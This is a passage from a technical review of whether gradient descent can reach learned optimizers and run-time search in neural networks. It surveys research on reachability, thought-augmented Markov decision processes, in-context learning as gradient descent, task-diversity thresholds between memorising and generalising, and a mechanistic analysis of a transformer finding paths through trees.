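Programmed search can make learned search less useful during play but still encourage it during training. AlphaZero's network learns to predict which moves the tree search will favour, and Ruoss and colleagues trained theirs on evaluations from Stockfish, which also searches. A network that looks ahead internally should be better at predicting the results of a search. Limiting the network to evaluating positions, as Hubinger and colleagues propose, doesn't fully remove this incentive, since looking a few moves ahead is a good way to evaluate a position.

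## Whether training can reach a learned optimizer

A programmer can add a complete search to a chess program in one go, but gradient descent has to build one through small changes to the weights, each chosen because it lowers the loss. So training may never arrive at search, even if search is the best and simplest solution to a task.

Hubinger and colleagues call this the problem of reachability. A learned algorithm is reachable if a path of small changes leads to it from the starting network, with performance improving nearly all the way. How much of the path can lack improvement depends on how well training can escape from solutions that no small change improves. The problem affects any method that works by local improvement, including genetic algorithms. Search may be especially hard to reach, because much of the algorithm might have to be in place before it improves performance at all.

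### Half a search

A network that solves mazes by breadth-first search has to spread labels outwards from the entrance, recognise the exit, trace the route back and turn it into a move. If the labels don't affect the output, better labels don't lower the loss, so there is no gradient towards improving them.

A toy calculation shows how quickly this gets worse as the number of parts grows. Suppose each part of a mechanism has a strength between 0 and 1, and the mechanism's usefulness is the product of these strengths. The benefit per unit of strength added to one part is the product of the other parts' strengths. If every part starts at 0.01 and grows at a rate proportional to that benefit, a mechanism with one part takes about 1 unit of time to reach full strength. Two parts take about 5 units, three take 99, and five take about 333,000. With several parts, performance hardly changes for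 most of that time and then rises sharply.

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, designed a task in which partial progress does not improve accuracy. The network is given a list of the links between 2n points, which form either one ring or two separate rings of n points each, and must determine whether two marked points are connected. Any n − 1 of the links look statistically the same in both cases, so a network that uses fewer than n links does no better than chance. A transformer with 10 million weights failed to learn the task within 100,000 training steps once n reached 7. Larger transformers did better, but the number of steps they needed also rose steeply with n.

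A transformer with enough layers can represent a solution, so the difficulty is in learning it. Abbe and colleagues studied a variant with either one ring or three. They proved that, as the rings grow, gradient descent does not do meaningfully better than guessing if the network's size and the training time grow only polynomially. The proof relies on some technical assumptions about the network and its starting weights.

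Most tasks reward partial progress, but not necessarily progress towards search. When Abbe and colleagues used random graphs with 24 points and 24 links instead of rings, a transformer passed 80% accuracy after about 2,000 steps. Further tests suggested that it relied on clues such as how many links each point had, rather than following paths. These clues help because points with many links are more likely to be connected to each other. A heuristic like this is easy to reach, and once it gets most answers right, it leaves less loss for search to remove.

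### What could bridge the gap

The simplest way for training to reach a learned optimizer is through a series of easier problems. One round of breadth-first search is enough for a maze whose exit is next to the entrance, two rounds are enough for an exit two steps away, and so on. If the training mazes have exits at all these distances, each added round improves performance immediately. If every exit is forty steps away, the first thirty-nine rounds may not improve performance at all.

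Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, proved a result of this kind for the task of following one item through a series of shuffles. Half the shuffles appear in the input, and the network has to learn the other half. With the doubling shortcut described earlier for mazes, a transformer needs only log₂ k + 1 layers to follow k pairs of shuffles, so sixteen pairs take five layers. But when training uses only full-length problems, a broad class of learning methods, often used as a model of gradient descent, needs a number of examples or computing steps that grows exponentially with k. If training also includes shorter problems, gradient descent needs a number of examples that grows only polynomially with k.

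The shorter problems can be mixed with the longer ones during training. The layers above a given layer receive almost no useful gradient until that layer works, so the network still learns the layers in order. The proof makes this easier by fixing some of the weights at the values the known solution needs, but Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern in a standard transformer. It failed to learn problems with four pairs of shuffles when trained only on those, but succeeded when the training data also included problems with one and two pairs.

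*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) points out that most hardness proofs show only that some function in a large class is hard to learn, so they provide little evidence about any particular function. Following shuffles also isn't search, because it never involves a choice of path, but these results concern long chains of dependent steps, which many searches also require.

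Another way to reward partial progress is to train the network on the intermediate steps of a solution. Abbe and colleagues found that this made the ring task learnable. According to an extension of their proof, giving the network space to write intermediate steps did not make the task learnable on its own, because nothing in training indicated what to write there.

A network might also learn the parts of a search from other tasks. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau*, trained transformers to infer rules from examples in the input. One rule was the parity of two hidden bits out of ten. A transformer trained on this rule alone made no real progress in a million steps. When one other kind of rule was added, progress began after 26,500 steps on average, and with five others it began after 2,300, although parity problems then made up only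 a sixth of the data. Kim and colleagues attribute the speed-up to structure that the tasks share, but one task, based on strings from random automata, took as long as before.

In the toy calculation, this is like starting with four of the five parts at full strength, which cuts the time from 333,000 units to 1. Task variety may therefore favour search by making it both more useful and easier to find, and the optimization budget leaves out the second effect.

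### Luck in the starting weights

Training starts from random weights, and some starting points are better than others. If all five parts in the toy calculation started at 0.02 instead of 0.01, the wait would be about one-eighth as long.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of random seeds by training small transformers hundreds of times with different seeds. The networks were trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers. At many network sizes, the results fell into two clusters, one where networks handled the longer numbers and one where they mostly failed. Above a minimum size, the proportion of successful runs rose gradually with network size.

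Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found the same in language models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten seeds at each size. In one test, some of the smaller models never learned to continue a repeated sequence, but all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did, and larger models generally learned it earlier.

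The skill depended on at least two attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. One head attended to the previous token and another copied the token to be repeated. Each model's performance jumped when it learned these patterns. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads into a version of the model saved just before the jump, it recovered most of the missing performance. The rest of the mechanism was therefore already largely in place. In a separate experiment on an artificial task, nudging a network's attention towards the correct pattern let it learn smoothly and almost at once.

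Searching is much more complex than repeating a sequence, and it would probably need more parts of the network to work together. But larger networks have more chances to start with a useful combination of parts, which fits Hubinger and colleagues' expectation that greater capacity makes learned optimizers easier to reach.

A lucky initialization probably gives training a good starting point rather than a finished algorithm. According to the lottery ticket hypothesis, a large random network contains a small subnetwork that could learn the task about as well as the full network if trained alone from the same starting weights. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018) reports that the weights in these subnetworks tended to change more during training than the others, so they did not start close to their final values. *Lottery Ticket Preserves Weight Correlation* (2021) notes that the effect hardly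 appears in deeper networks trained with large learning rates.

### Thinking as an action

It is easier to analyse whether training can reach a learned optimizer when thinking is an action the agent chooses step by step. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) studies agents that learn from rewards alone, without a built-in model for predicting the results of their actions.

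The usual mathematical setting is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each action. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. A policy chooses an action in each state, and its value v is the expected total discounted reward.

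Hanna and Corrado add thought states and thought actions to a Markov decision process, making a *thought Markov decision process*. At each step, the agent sees the environment state s and its own thought state τ, and takes either an ordinary action or a thought action. An ordinary action affects the environment and may earn a reward, but doesn't change τ. A thought action changes τ but not s and earns no reward, so thinking can help only by changing what the agent does next.

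This is broader than search. A thought might be a step in comparing two routes or a single word that triggers a different habit.

Their first result is that an optimal policy never thinks when thinking delays reward. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose an optimal policy takes a thought action in environment state s and thought state τ.
2. It can't go on thinking forever, because thinking earns nothing and the agent could reach a positive reward by acting. So after some number k of thoughts, it arrives at a thought state τ* in which it acts.
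3. The environment has not changed in the meantime, and the rewards now come k steps later. So v(s, τ) = γ^k × v(s, τ*).
4. An agent that skipped the k thoughts and took the same ordinary actions would collect the same rewards k steps sooner. Its value would be v(s, τ*), which is larger because γ is below 1. The original policy was therefore not optimal.

With γ = 0.9, two thoughts reduce the value by 19%. If γ = 1, waiting does not reduce the value, and an optimal policy may think or not.

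### When learning selects a thought

Agents still have to learn the optimal policy, and thinking can appear along the way. Hanna and Corrado analyse policy iteration, a method that repeats two steps. It calculates the value of the current policy in every state, and then switches each state to whichever action looks best, assuming the agent follows the old policy afterwards. The options in state (s, τ) are worth

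ordinary action a: r(s, a) + γ × (expected v at the next environment state, with τ unchanged)

thought action leading to τ′: γ × v(s, τ′)

Suppose the current policy takes an ordinary action in (s, τ), and the update switches to a thought that changes τ to τ′. The thought must be worth more than every ordinary action, including the current one, which has value v(s, τ). So γ × v(s, τ′) > v(s, τ), and therefore v(s, τ′) > v(s, τ). This result, their Theorem 5, means that the update switches to a thought only if the agent would do better after having it under its current policy.

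The discount makes the requirement slightly stricter than the theorem's conclusion. At γ = 0.9, the value of the policy after the thought must be at least 11% higher than that of the present one. Even then, some ordinary action may be better than thinking. If the agent starts with the same behaviour in every thought state, thinking has no advantage and the update never selects it.

Their example has ten environment states in a row, with a goal at the right-hand end, and two thought states. In thought state 0, the agent at first always moves left, away from the goal. In thought state 1, it always moves right. The table shows how the policy in thought state 0 changes if entering the goal earns 1, γ is 0.9, and the policy keeps its current action in a state when another is equally good.

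| Iterations | States where the agent moves right at once | States where it thinks first | Value nine steps from the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | 0 |
| 1 | 1 step from the goal | 2–9 steps from the goal | 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.387 |
| 4 | 1–4 steps from the goal | 5–9 steps from the goal | 0.387 |
| 10 | All nine | None | 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.430 |

In the first iteration, moving right from a distant state appears to have no value, because the agent would then go back to moving left. A single switch to thought state 1 gives it a complete route to the goal. Direct movement then spreads outwards from the goal, one state per iteration, and replaces switching. By the tenth iteration, the agent has learned the whole route in thought state 0.

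How long thinking lasts here depends on how ties are broken. After the first iteration, thinking now and moving first are equally good in every state at least three steps from the goal. If ties went to moving, thinking would disappear after the second iteration.

Policy iteration needs exact values for every state, but most agents learn by trial and error. Hanna and Corrado therefore also ask when thoughts make a reward easier to find. Suppose an agent has at least a 1% chance of reaching the goal without thinking and a 50% chance after a certain thought. If it tries that thought at least 10% of the time, it has at least a 5% chance of reaching the goal that way, so thinking helps. If it tries the thought only 1% of the time, the figure is 0.5%, which is too low for this argument to show that thinking helps.

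### Tests on language models and a small grid

Language models train on vast amounts of text before reinforcement learning, so they may already perform better after writing certain things. Hanna and Corrado tested this by having 11 open models from five families add five four-digit numbers, either answering immediately or with the running totals included in the prompt. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 7.2% without the totals and from 28.5% to 96.1% with them. Qwen2.5-7B went from 5.1% to 96.1%, and Llama-2-7B from 0% to 48.8%.

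Every model therefore met the theorem's condition, but the experimenters made the test easier by supplying correct running totals. A model asked for 5709 + 2890 + 4937 + 6482 + 6850 had only to add 20018 and 6850. The test doesn't show how often a model would write the running totals itself, or get them right. Hanna and Corrado also did not go on to train these models with reinforcement learning.

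Other work on language models fits the theory. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) found that training gave more credit to answers that resembled written reasoning. *InftyThink+* (2026) found that a new reasoning format improved steadily only if the model had practised it before reinforcement learning began.

In their other experiment, Hanna and Corrado built the right starting point from scratch by training a transformer to imitate an agent on a 5×5 grid. At each step, with probability 0.25, this agent announced a randomly chosen letter, A or B. It headed for the lower right corner after an A and the upper left after a B. The letters had no effect on the grid, but the transformer learned to associate them with the two destinations.

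Reinforcement learning then set a new task, which was to visit the lower right corner and then the upper left. The agent earned 1 for success and 0 otherwise. Hanna and Corrado compared four versions over five runs each:

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Pre-trained, may output letters | Learned much faster than the others |
| Pre-trained, letters blocked | Began to learn, but took many more iterations |
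| Untrained, may output letters | Did not learn |
| Untrained, letters blocked | Did not learn |

The successful agent output A, went to the first corner, then output B and went to the second. Letters fell from about 30% of its actions and levelled off at about 15%, or roughly two per episode. So by the end of training, most of the unnecessary thinking had disappeared and the useful part remained.

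The pre-trained version without letters learned because ordinary moves could also trigger a skill it already had. For instance, after two or three moves down in a row, the transformer tended to keep heading for the lower right corner. Thoughts were an easier trigger. This supports the claim that pre-training on several tasks can make thinking reachable, but the agent was choosing between two stored routes, and nothing suggests that it compared them by predicting their outcomes.

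### Does thinking last?

If the ten-state example is typical, run-time thinking is temporary. The agent thinks while its direct responses are poor, and reinforcement learning gradually improves those responses until thinking is no longer needed. A learned search could disappear in the same way, leaving heuristics that reproduce its results.

This conclusion depends on three assumptions. The first is that the environment waits while the agent thinks, which is reasonable for a board game but not for driving. A changing environment would usually make thinking a greater disadvantage. The second is that thinking and acting take equally long. If thoughts were much quicker than actions, the pressure to remove them would be weaker. The third is that rewards are never negative, since otherwise an agent that expected only penalties could think forever to put them off.

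The most important assumption is that the agent can store any policy. Step 4 of the proof replaces a thought with the action it would have led to. A table with a separate entry for every state can always do this, but a network with limited capacity may not be able to. Hanna and Corrado leave open whether thinking becomes more useful under such limits, and suggest it might let an agent quickly reuse existing abilities on tasks it has never seen or has forgotten.

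An invented example suggests that search could last indefinitely. Suppose a network faces 1,000 equally common mazes, has room to store the answers to 600 and guesses the rest correctly half the time. If a correct answer earns 1, its average reward is 0.8. Suppose also that a search procedure takes up as much room as 100 answers and always finds the exit after five thoughts, each of which multiplies the reward by γ = 0.99. The network can then store 500 answers and search in the other 500 mazes, where it earns 0.99⁵, or about 0.95. This raises its average to about 0.98. With room for all 1,000 answers it would earn 1 without thinking, so search persists in this example only because the network is too small to store every answer.

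## Experiments on task variety and in-context learning

The thousand-maze network is hypothetical, but researchers have found trained transformers that do something close to optimization at run time, and some are small enough for researchers to work out how. They are trained on the line-fitting task described earlier, in which a network predicts a new output from example pairs that follow a hidden rule. Every training sequence follows a new rule, so storing the rules would not help.

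### Gradient steps in an attention layer

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that a single attention layer can solve this task by taking a step of gradient descent. Suppose the rule is y = wx and the starting guess for w is 0. One step on the squared error over n examples changes the guess to

w = (η/n) × (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₙyₙ)

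where η sets the size of the step. The prediction for a new input x is therefore

wx = (η/n) × [y₁(x₁x) + y₂(x₂x) + … + yₙ(xₙx)]

An attention layer computes sums of this form. It multiplies the new input by each earlier one to get a score, then adds up the earlier outputs, weighted by their scores. This gives the prediction without computing w explicitly.

More layers can take more gradient descent steps. Each layer subtracts the part of every example's output that the current guess accounts for, and the next layer fits what is left. Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), η is 0.3 and the new input is 3, so the right answer is 6. One layer predicts 4.5, two predict 5.63 and three predict 5.91.

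The hand-built layer only proves that suitable weights exist. To find out whether training produces them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer on problems with ten examples and ten input features. Its predictions were almost identical to those of the hand-built layer. After they corrected for a difference in scale, the average of the trained and hand-built weights worked as well as either set. Both layers showed the same rise in error on inputs larger than those in training. When they applied the trained layer several times in a row with a smaller step size, the error kept falling, although they had trained it to be applied only once.

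The experiment had favourable conditions. The examples contained no noise, and each input was already joined to its output. The layer also had no softmax, which turns attention scores into positive weights that add up to one. When inputs and outputs arrived separately, a two-layer network used its first layer to join them and its second to take one gradient step. This took about ten times as much training and worked only with a softmax in the first layer. Networks closer to standard transformers matched gradient descent less closely.

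Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent. A five-layer network matched a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each step, once the experimenters had tuned two numbers per layer. But averaging the trained and hand-built weights now made performance worse, so the evidence that the two algorithms are the same is weaker for deeper networks.

Von Oswald and colleagues describe their trained transformers as mesa-optimizers. One objection is that a single layer without a softmax can hardly learn anything else. In *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) write out everything such a layer can compute. After dropping the terms that don't help, they are left with a learned matrix applied to the sum of inputs times outputs, plus a term based on the squared outputs. According to *Solvable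 dynamical model of in-context learning* (Bai and Huang, 2026), the ideal solution for long inputs multiplies that sum by a constant, so training had to set little more than a step size.

A single step may also involve little optimization, since one layer produces only one weighted sum. Several layers do improve a guess repeatedly, which is optimization over lines, but they never compare two guesses and keep the better one. The error falls because each update is a good one, and the network does not check whether it fell.

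In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) called for more experiments on whether trained networks match such constructions, which was still an open question for larger transformers. Von Oswald and colleagues had themselves cautioned that gradient descent may be only one of many mechanisms behind in-context learning.

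### An optimizer built into the layer

Some of the same researchers later built the optimizer into the network. *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model in which each layer solves a fitting problem as the model processes the text. In an attention layer, every position supplies a key and a value, which here serve as x and y. A MesaNet layer finds the linear map that best predicts all the values so far from their keys, giving older positions less weight where that helps. It then applies the map to the current position's query.

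Conjugate gradient, a standard iterative method, finds the map. The models normally ran it for 30 steps. When allowed to stop once its answer was accurate enough, it took about nine steps on average, with no loss in performance. In each layer, one or two attention heads needed more steps as the text grew longer.

This is run-time optimization in a much fuller sense than a single gradient step, since the layer has an explicit loss and keeps reducing it until it is close to the minimum. But programmers wrote the optimizer, and training only determines which problem each layer solves, by setting the keys and values. MesaNet can therefore help show whether such optimization is useful, but it provides no evidence that training would discover it.

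MesaNet seems moderately useful. At a billion parameters, it predicted text about as well as an ordinary transformer and better than most comparable recurrent models. When given examples, it solved more word-scrambling puzzles than the transformer (10.1% against 7.0%), but it was worse at recalling facts from the input (41.8% against 52.3%). It also needs more computation at run time than other recurrent models.

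### A threshold in the number of tasks

In the line-fitting experiments, no rule appeared twice in training. If training used only a few rules, a network could store them all and identify which one applies. Raventós and colleagues measured how many rules training must include before a transformer stops doing this.

They compared the transformer with two ideal predictors. The memorising predictor keeps a list of the training rules, weights each by how well it fits the examples so far, and averages their predictions. The generalising predictor uses ridge regression, a standard formula for fitting a line to noisy data, and works equally well on rules it has never seen. The memorising predictor is the best possible on the training rules, so a network that generalises has a higher training loss than one that matches the memorising predictor.

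With eight input features and up to 64 training rules, the transformer matched the memorising predictor. As the number of rules grew, it moved towards ridge regression. Extra training on the same rules pushed the transformer towards memorising when the number of rules was below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768, and towards ridge regression when it was above.

In a smaller transformer, the threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 rules, and making that transformer wider or deeper raised it. A larger network evidently keeps memorising up to a higher number of rules, as the thousand-maze example would suggest. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold but also made the predictions worse. Doubling the number of input features roughly doubled the threshold, a modest increase given that the range of possible rules grows exponentially.

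### Four strategies for predicting a Markov chain

Raventós and colleagues compared only the networks' predictions. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) also worked out which internal circuits produce the predictions and why one circuit replaces another.

The networks learn Markov chains, which are random processes where the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain has ten states and a table of probabilities for moving between them. The experimenters generate K chains at random and keep them fixed throughout training. Each network receives a sequence from one of the chains, with no label to identify the chain, and predicts the next state. The network has two layers, each with an attention block followed by a feedforward block that processes each position separately.

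A network can use four strategies. Two generalise to new chains, and two rely on the chains stored in the weights. Each group has one strategy that counts single states and one that counts pairs of neighbouring states.

| Strategy | How it predicts the next state | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 1-Gen | From how often each state has occurred in the sequence | Attention averages over the sequence, and a feedforward block turns the average into a prediction |
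| 2-Gen | From what followed earlier occurrences of the current state | The first attention block labels each state with the one before it, and the second finds labels that match the current state and copies the states that carry them |
| 1-Mem | Identifies the chain from its state frequencies and recalls its probabilities | The network combines the same average with the current state and decodes the result |
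| 2-Mem | Identifies the chain from neighbouring pairs and recalls its probabilities | The first layer encodes each pair, the second attention block averages the codes, and the last feedforward block decodes the average together with the current state |

In the sequence A B A C A B A, four of the seven states are A, so 1-Gen gives A the highest probability, although A has never followed A. 2-Gen uses the states that followed the first three As, which were B, C and B, and predicts B with probability 2/3. Its circuit is an induction head, the same kind of two-part mechanism that lets language models continue a repeated sequence.

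Memorising the training chains has an advantage even on new sequences from those chains. A short sequence is often enough to tell which of a few hundred known chains produced it, whereas learning a new chain means estimating 90 independent probabilities (nine for each of ten states).

Gibson and colleagues traced the circuits by replacing the signal on one internal connection at a time with its average and measuring how much the predictions changed. They tested the 2-Mem circuit further by patching the averaged code, which they call a task vector, from a sequence generated by one chain into the network while it processed a sequence from another. The network then predicted according to the first chain's probabilities. This is good causal evidence that the rest of the network uses the task vector to select which chain to apply. Networks restricted to slightly modified versions of the traced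 circuits kept much of their performance, so the circuits account for most, but perhaps not all, of the behaviour.

### Three ranges of task variety

All the networks begin with 1-Gen. What they learn next depends on the number of training chains. With fewer than about 94 (K₁\*), a network switches to 1-Mem and then gradually to 2-Mem, and never predicts new chains well. With between 94 and about 7,000 (K₂\*), it suddenly learns 2-Gen and predicts new chains as well as possible, but later drifts into 2-Mem and loses this ability. With more than 7,000, it seems to keep 2-Gen indefinitely.

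In the middle range, the network therefore generalises only temporarily before it memorises, the reverse of the order in grokking. The order probably differs because memorising gives better predictions on the training chains here, so continued training favours it, whereas in modular addition a general rule can get the training examples right as often as a memorised table. A developer who tested such a network too early would conclude that it had learned a general method.

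*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) reports an experiment in which in-context learning appeared and then gave way to a mixture of stored and in-context strategies rather than to pure memorisation. In-context learning and the mixed strategy competed but also helped each other, and in-context learning emerged partly because of this interaction.

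### The first threshold as a race

Gibson and colleagues explain the lower threshold as a race between circuits. Above K₁\*, the time 2-Gen takes to form doesn't depend on the number of chains, but memorising takes longer when there are more chains to store. 2-Gen therefore forms first only when there are enough chains.

The race has a clear winner because a small lead reinforces itself. Suppose the network mixes the predictions of two circuits:

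prediction = θ × (prediction of circuit a) + (1 − θ) × (prediction of circuit b)

Training raises θ whenever circuit a gives the correct next state a higher probability than circuit b. But θ also scales the training signal each circuit receives. At θ = 0.9, circuit a gets a signal nine times as strong as circuit b, other things being equal. The circuit that falls behind therefore learns more slowly, even if it would have been better in the end.

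Networks near the threshold behave as this predicts. At K = 94, the experimenters trained 64 networks with different random starting weights. Some formed the induction head early, others had not formed it after 50,000 training steps, and few formed it at times in between. As with the slot-machine networks described earlier, training near a boundary doesn't reliably produce the better solution.

Gibson and colleagues tested the explanation more directly with two perturbations. The first weakened the gradient for the part of the first attention block that attends to the previous state, which slowed the growth of the 2-Gen circuit and roughly doubled K₁\*. The second fed the identity of the chain directly into the last feedforward block, which sped up memorising and raised K₁\* about tenfold.

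The gradient experiment is the more convincing of the two because it changed only the speed of learning, not which solutions the network could represent or their losses. Supplying the chain's identity makes memorising easier as well as faster, since the network no longer has to infer which chain it is seeing. Both perturbations favoured memorising, so a useful further test would be to speed up 2-Gen, which should lower the threshold.

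### How the general circuit forms

The induction head is a small example of the reachability problem, because its two parts are useful only together. By a rough calculation, small increases in either part alone leave the loss unchanged, so training should not start to form the head.

Gibson and colleagues did a more careful calculation with a simplified transformer and found two weak effects that start the learning. One is that a random chain is slightly more likely than chance to return to the state it was in two steps earlier. With ten states, the average probability is about 10.8% rather than 10%, so a network can lower its loss a little by attending more to the previous state. The other is a faint correlation that rewards matching states with their labels. Neither effect has much to do with the final algorithm, but both move the weights towards it. Once both parts of the algorithm are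 strong enough, the loss drops sharply.

They checked this by altering the sequences to remove the first effect. Attention to the previous state, which had grown in proportion to training time, then grew with the square of training time, as the theory predicted, because it now depended on the other part growing first. The calculation also predicts how the waiting time increases with sequence length. A more complete transformer trained by plain gradient descent matched this prediction, but more sophisticated training methods and position encodings added effects that the theory leaves out.

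So gradient descent can still learn a mechanism whose parts are useless alone if each part happens to reduce the loss on the training data for some other reason. It might learn a search procedure this way too, but that would probably take more luck because a search procedure has more parts.

### The second threshold as a storage limit

The evidence for the upper threshold is less direct. Nobody can train a network forever to check that it never memorises, and the loss above the estimated threshold was still falling slowly. Gibson and colleagues instead measured how long 2-Gen lasted before the network did better on its training chains than 2-Gen could. The wait grew roughly as

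1/(K₂\* − K)²

and the best fit put K₂\* at about 7,000. This term is 36 times as large at 6,000 chains as at 1,000. Another estimate came from the share of training chains that networks memorised, which fell steadily beyond about 256 chains and would reach zero at about 5,000. The two figures agree reasonably well, but both are extrapolations.

Limited storage is a plausible cause, because 7,000 chains have 630,000 independent probabilities. To find where the limit lies, the experimenters built a simplified version of the 2-Mem circuit that encodes pairs of states, averages the codes into a task vector and decodes it. Adding a layer to the encoder hardly changed the number of chains at which memorising stopped being advantageous, but removing one from the decoder cut that number by a factor of ten. Enlarging the task vector raised the number steeply, up to about 100 dimensions. The main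 difficulty therefore seems to be turning a task vector back into the right probabilities, while telling the chains apart seems comparatively easy. Gibson and colleagues call this explanation likely but not established, because it rests partly on the simplified model.

With enough chains and a large enough task vector, the stripped-down circuit could also generalise, predicting new chains about as well as 2-Gen despite having no induction head. So the same circuit can memorise or generalise, and two different circuits can produce the same generalising behaviour. In both cases, the predictions alone would not show which mechanism the network uses.

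### Fit against complexity

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* predicts the choice between memorising and generalising without looking inside the network. It treats training as a process that gradually changes the odds between the two ideal predictors. After T training steps,

log odds of memorising = γ × T^(1 − α) × ΔL − ln 2 × (C_M^β − C_G^β)

Here ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training tasks. C_M and C_G are the description lengths of the memorising and generalising predictors, which the researchers estimated by compressing the code and data for each. They fitted α, β and γ to the network's behaviour.

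The memorising predictor has a longer description because it includes the tasks themselves. Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the network generalises. The fit term grows with training, and once it exceeds the complexity term, the network memorises. With more tasks, C_M is larger and the switch comes later. If α were one half, doubling the complexity term would quadruple the time to the switch. The advantage in fit also shrinks as the training tasks cover more of the space of possible tasks, which delays the switch further. In the experiments, the delay grew faster than linearly with the number of tasks.

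The researchers tested the formula on line fitting, a classification task, and a task where the network estimates the mix of coloured balls in an urn. They fitted the formula's three numbers on some of the networks and used it to predict the rest. In line fitting, the formula explained 97% of the variation in the transformers' predictions, and it did about as well on the other tasks. Wider networks memorised more readily, which appeared in the formula as a smaller penalty on complexity.

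This is some of the best evidence that something like description length influences what networks learn. However, the complexity penalty is fitted, and both predictors are chosen in advance. In the gradient experiment by Gibson and colleagues, slowing one circuit also doubled the number of chains at which networks began to generalise, without changing either predictor's loss or description length. The formula could account for this only by changing the fitted numbers.

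Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, derived a similar pattern from the data alone, with nothing fitted. They studied the urn task in the form of documents, where each of D topics has its own word frequencies. With V words in the vocabulary, a general predictor needs only to count. If a word has appeared c times in the first t words, the best estimate of its probability in a new topic is

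(c + 1)/(t + V)

Learning this rule means estimating about V² numbers, however many topics there are. Memorising the topics means estimating D(V − 1) numbers. With M training words in total, the best possible memorising learner still has an average excess loss of about

D(V − 1)/(2M)

With 32 words and 512 topics, for example, the general rule involves 1,024 numbers and the topics involve 15,872. Reducing the excess loss to 0.01 takes about 794,000 training words, and twice as many topics would take twice as many words. Adding topics therefore prolongs the period in which the general rule is better. The behaviour of small transformers closely matched these predictions.

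Studies disagree about whether task variety prevents memorising or only delays it. Raventós and colleagues found that above their task-variety threshold, more training made networks generalise better. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* reports a slow drift towards memorising even with many tasks, though the switch could take arbitrarily long. Cagnetta and Christensen argue that a network with enough capacity and data must eventually memorise. These results could be consistent if variety only delays memorising in a network with unlimited capacity but can prevent it in one with limited capacity. It is unclear which case applies to large language models, since their capacity and the variety of their training data are both enormous.

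### How far the general solution extends

A network that generalises to new tasks may do so only within the task families it was trained on. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* that "task diversity" in this literature can mean either the number of tasks drawn from one family, as in the threshold experiments, or the number of different families.

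They analysed the second meaning mathematically for a single attention layer without a softmax. Suppose the output depends on features 1 and 2 in some training tasks, and on features 2 and 3 in others. The trained layer can also handle a task that depends on features 1 and 3, a combination absent from training, but it fails when the output depends on feature 4. In their model, the layer generalises to everything the training tasks span, but to nothing outside that span. Variety also sped up learning, because the layer learned the shared feature from all the tasks. This supports Kim and colleagues' explanation of why training on several kinds of task shortens the initial plateau.

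Letey and colleagues derived an exact formula for the error of a similar layer when training and test tasks differ. Adding training tasks from the same family reduces the error if training and test tasks are well matched, but can increase it if they are poorly matched, for instance because the test depends on features that rarely mattered in training. Presumably the layer learns more accurately that it can ignore those features. Their measure of how well training and test tasks match also predicted the performance of more realistic transformers.

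### Counting without comparing

The optimization-budget model predicts that task variety will move work from training to run time, and in these experiments it did. The induction head finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages what followed them, while ridge regression computes its answer from a formula. Both procedures work on tasks the network has never seen, but neither is search, because neither generates several answers and chooses between them.

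The memorising predictors come closer to comparing candidates. An ideal one goes through its stored tasks and weights each by how well it fits the input. Gibson and colleagues found signs of this in the 2-Mem circuit, where the task vectors seemed to encode how probable each training chain was. But the network does this by averaging and decoding, so it need not score the chains one at a time. As task variety increased, networks moved from weighing stored candidates to plain counting, the opposite of what one would expect if generality required search.

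Counting is enough because the tasks only require predicting the next state or the next output. Finding the most probable route from one state to another in exactly four steps would be harder, even on the same chains. There are 1,000 possible routes, because each route passes through three states in between. An efficient method would keep only the best route to each state after every step, but it would still have to compare routes. A network that had learned the transition probabilities perfectly would still need to make those comparisons.

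## Experiments that train networks on search and optimization problems

Training should be most likely to produce search on route-finding tasks, in which a network has to output the next step towards a goal.

### Paths through trees

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024), Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million weights to find paths through 16-node binary trees. The network received a shuffled list of the tree's links, the root and a goal leaf, and had to output every node on the path from root to goal. After training on 150,000 trees, it got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees. The training set contained only a small fraction of the possible trees, so memorisation can't explain its accuracy.

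The network mostly works backwards from the goal. Each node has only one parent, so this avoids the choice it would face at every fork if it worked forwards from the root. The first layer attaches each node's parent to it and copies the goal to the position where the network will output its answer. Each later layer looks up the parent of the latest node in the chain and adds it, so six layers can climb five links.

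To test this account, the researchers replaced each layer's attention output with its output on a different tree that had the same node at that point in the chain. The network performed almost as well as before on paths of up to five links.

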